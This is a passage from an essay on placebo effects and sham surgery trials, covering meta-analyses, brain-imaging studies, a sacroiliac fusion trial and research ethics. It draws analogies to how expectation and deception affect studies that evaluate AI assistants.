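| Cochrane, placebo against no treatment | 0.26 (0.19 to 0.32) | 0.13 (0.02 to 0.24) |
| Fendel and colleagues, open-label placebo against controls | 0.39 (0.30 to 0.49) | 0.09 (−0.12 to 0.29) |

The two camps therefore disagree mainly about what the figures mean. Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche warn that a real effect on how patients feel is hard to distinguish from biased reporting. But their own data are mixed on this point, because in trials that counted how many people had a bad outcome, placebos reduced the risk by about 7% whether patients or observers did the reporting.

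The reported placebo effect is larger in open-label trials, where people know the pill is inert, than in trials where it might be real, which would be surprising if the difference were real. The hopeful explanations given in open-label trials may be responsible, since researchers in ordinary trials rarely promise anything. But the open-label trials were also mostly small, and the Cochrane review found larger effects in small trials and in those set up to study placebos.

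For pain, the average effect in the Cochrane review was 0.28 standard deviations. On Moseley's knee scale that would be 6 or 7 points, about half the minimal important difference. The effect varied widely between trials. It was 0.68 in four similar acupuncture trials by overlapping teams and 0.13 in three other pain trials. Only 16 of the 202 trials had a low risk of bias, and even among those, the effect on pain ranged from negligible to large enough to matter.

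### Looking for relief in the brain

If patients reported less pain only to be polite, their brains should respond to the pain as before. Ashar's team scanned patients while inflating a balloon under their backs to cause pain. After the open-label injection, activity rose in frontal regions that help regulate pain and fell in parts of the thalamus, which relays signals from the body. Politeness alone would not obviously cause these changes, but the patients knew they had been treated and may have approached the scan differently.

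Larger studies of volunteers have produced different results on how early in pain processing placebos act. *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes* reports an experiment with 392 people in which a placebo clearly reduced reported pain and changed activity in brain regions involved in motivation and value, but did not reduce the brain measures most closely tied to incoming pain signals. *Meta-analysis of neural systems underlying placebo analgesia from individual participant fMRI data*, which pooled scans from 603 people, found reduced activity in a part of the thalamus that handles pain signals. An earlier analysis by the same group had found small effects on one of the measures that did not change in the 392-person experiment.

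Neither result settles whether the relief is genuine. How much a pain bothers someone is part of the pain, so a placebo that changed only how someone evaluates the pain could still provide real relief. But people also evaluate a sensation when they decide what number to give a researcher, and a scan can't easily separate the two kinds of evaluation.

Pontén, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing genuine and sham surgery for sacroiliac joint pain*, combined patients' reports, pain tests and brain scans in a sham-controlled trial. The sacroiliac joints connect the base of the spine to the pelvis, and surgeons sometimes fuse a painful one with implants. At a Stockholm hospital, 11 patients had the fusion and 12 had a sham. The team assessed them the day before surgery and again six months after it, when the patients still did not know which operation they had received.

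| Outcome at six months | Fusion compared with sham |
|---|---|
| Average pain over the past week (0 to 100) | 22.4 points lower (interval 1.0 to 43.7) |
| Pain while lying in the scanner (0 to 100) | 18.9 points lower (0.25 to 37.6) |
| Pain at the operated joint | No difference (P = 0.99) |
| Pressure needed to cause pain at the joint | No significant difference in change (P = 0.69) |
| Brain connections at rest | One of seven networks differed, but not after correction for multiple tests |

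Three patients who improved dramatically account for much of the operation's apparent advantage in the first row. If fusion relieves pain by stabilising the joint, pain at the joint should have improved more after fusion than after the sham. It didn't, and the larger two-hospital trial that included these patients found no difference on that measure either. But 22 patients with follow-up data are far too few to establish that fusion and the sham are equivalent.

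The pressure test is also partly subjective, because patients have to say when the pressure starts to hurt. Expectation and politeness can influence that answer, though patients may find it harder to remember and deliberately adjust than a rating out of 100.

Pain over the past week fell across the two groups combined. It hardly changed on average in seven patients who had no operation, and Pontén and colleagues infer that the sham group improved because of placebo effects. They acknowledge that they recruited those seven separately instead of randomising them. Changes among the six they could follow up ranged from 35 points worse to 36 points better, so the average is weak evidence of how the sham patients would have fared without surgery.

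### When a changed report is the benefit

For pain, low mood or nausea, the outcome is what the person feels, and their report is the best evidence of it. If someone sincerely reports less pain because they expected relief, they have less pain, and it seems wrong to say that the treatment did nothing for them. The evidence suggests that expecting relief can reduce symptoms, though usually only modestly, and that an unknown share of the measured improvement comes from patients reporting relief out of politeness.

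Real relief doesn't by itself justify the treatment that produced it. If a sham operation relieves pain as well as a real one, patients don't need bone removed, and a conversation or a course of exercise might provide similar relief without an anaesthetic. Relief can also be dangerous when pain or breathlessness is a warning. For example, asthma patients can feel better on a placebo although their airways are no more open.

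Unlike relief, the correctness of an answer doesn't depend on what the user expects. If an assistant gives the wrong dose of a medicine or writes a program that deletes the wrong files, the user's satisfaction doesn't correct the mistake. Expectation may even do harm, because a user who trusts the answer is less likely to check it. For a factual question, a legal summary or a piece of code, the part of a rating that comes from the name or the description is measurement error.

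Expectation can still affect people's actual performance. Faria and colleagues describe a secondary analysis in which medical students with high test anxiety did better on a test if they had taken an open-label placebo. If that result holds up, the benefit is real, because the placebo would have helped the students answer correctly. The evidence for this benefit is their test scores, not how well they thought they had done.

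Many conversations with an assistant involve both kinds of outcome. One of Surge AI's evaluators said that GPT-4o made them feel as though they were talking to a friend, while GPT-5 met their need for logic but not for connection. Feeling understood is a felt state, so the evaluator's report is good evidence that GPT-4o provided it, but poor evidence that GPT-4o's advice was right. A study of such conversations should measure feeling understood and the accuracy of the advice separately, and not let a high score on one offset a low score on the other.

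### Risk, consent and deception

A sham operation exposes patients to anaesthesia and a wound for the sake of other people. *Sham surgery* (Bunzli, Dowsey and Choong, 2018) lists the American Medical Association's requirements for considering this acceptable. No other design should give the same data, the risks should be relatively small, and investigators must take particular care over consent. The condition being treated should be known to respond to placebos, and the trial should not be testing a minor change to an existing operation. If the real treatment proves effective, sham patients must be able to have it. The 2013 Declaration of Helsinki, an international code for medical research, adds that patients who get a placebo must not risk serious or irreversible harm by missing the best proven treatment.

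Bunzli and colleagues assessed ten published orthopaedic sham trials against a separate list of six ethical criteria, and only two met all six. Seven used shams that went beyond anaesthesia and a cut in the skin, for example by entering the joint, which can cause infection. Bunzli and colleagues call these extra steps unnecessary. That judgement seems too strict when a trial aims to isolate one part of an operation, as the shoulder trials did, but those patients did take on extra risk so that investigators could ask a narrower question.

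These risks are harder to justify when a trial is too small. In one trial of meniscus surgery, investigators planned to recruit 100 patients but stopped after about 44. Ten of the 22 sham patients had learned their assignment, and eight of them went on to have the real operation. The sham patients had accepted the risks of an operation for a study that was unlikely to answer its question. Investigators therefore need a realistic estimate of how many patients they can recruit, as well as how many the trial requires, before they operate on anyone.

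Writing out a statement in their charts made the risk hard for Moseley's patients to overlook, since this is harder to do absent-mindedly than signing a form. They wrote that the sham would not help, which is the opposite of the hopeful explanation given to patients in open-label placebo trials, so any relief in the sham group came despite that message.

Those patients knew what they might get, whereas a sham AI works only if researchers tell people something false. The physical risk is usually trivial, so the main concerns are consent and how people might act on the false belief. The sham AI teams explained the deception at the end, so people could object only after taking part. A warning in the consent form, as in authorised deception, would also let them choose beforehand.

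The length of the deception matters. *Placebo analgesia persistence* describes a pain experiment in which researchers secretly turned down the heat wherever they had applied a fake anaesthetic cream, so that 30 volunteers would believe the cream worked. They kept up the deception for five sessions, two weeks apart, before revealing it. Believing in a fake skin cream for two months is unlikely to affect anyone's life much. But someone who believed for two months that an AI was improving their judgement might take on harder work or bigger risks outside the study, and an explanation at the end couldn't undo those decisions.

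Investigators comparing two working assistants can usually avoid deceiving participants. Before the study begins, they can explain that two systems will answer, that the systems' names will stay hidden until after the vote, and that some people will see the answers in a different order. Anyone who objects can then decline to take part.
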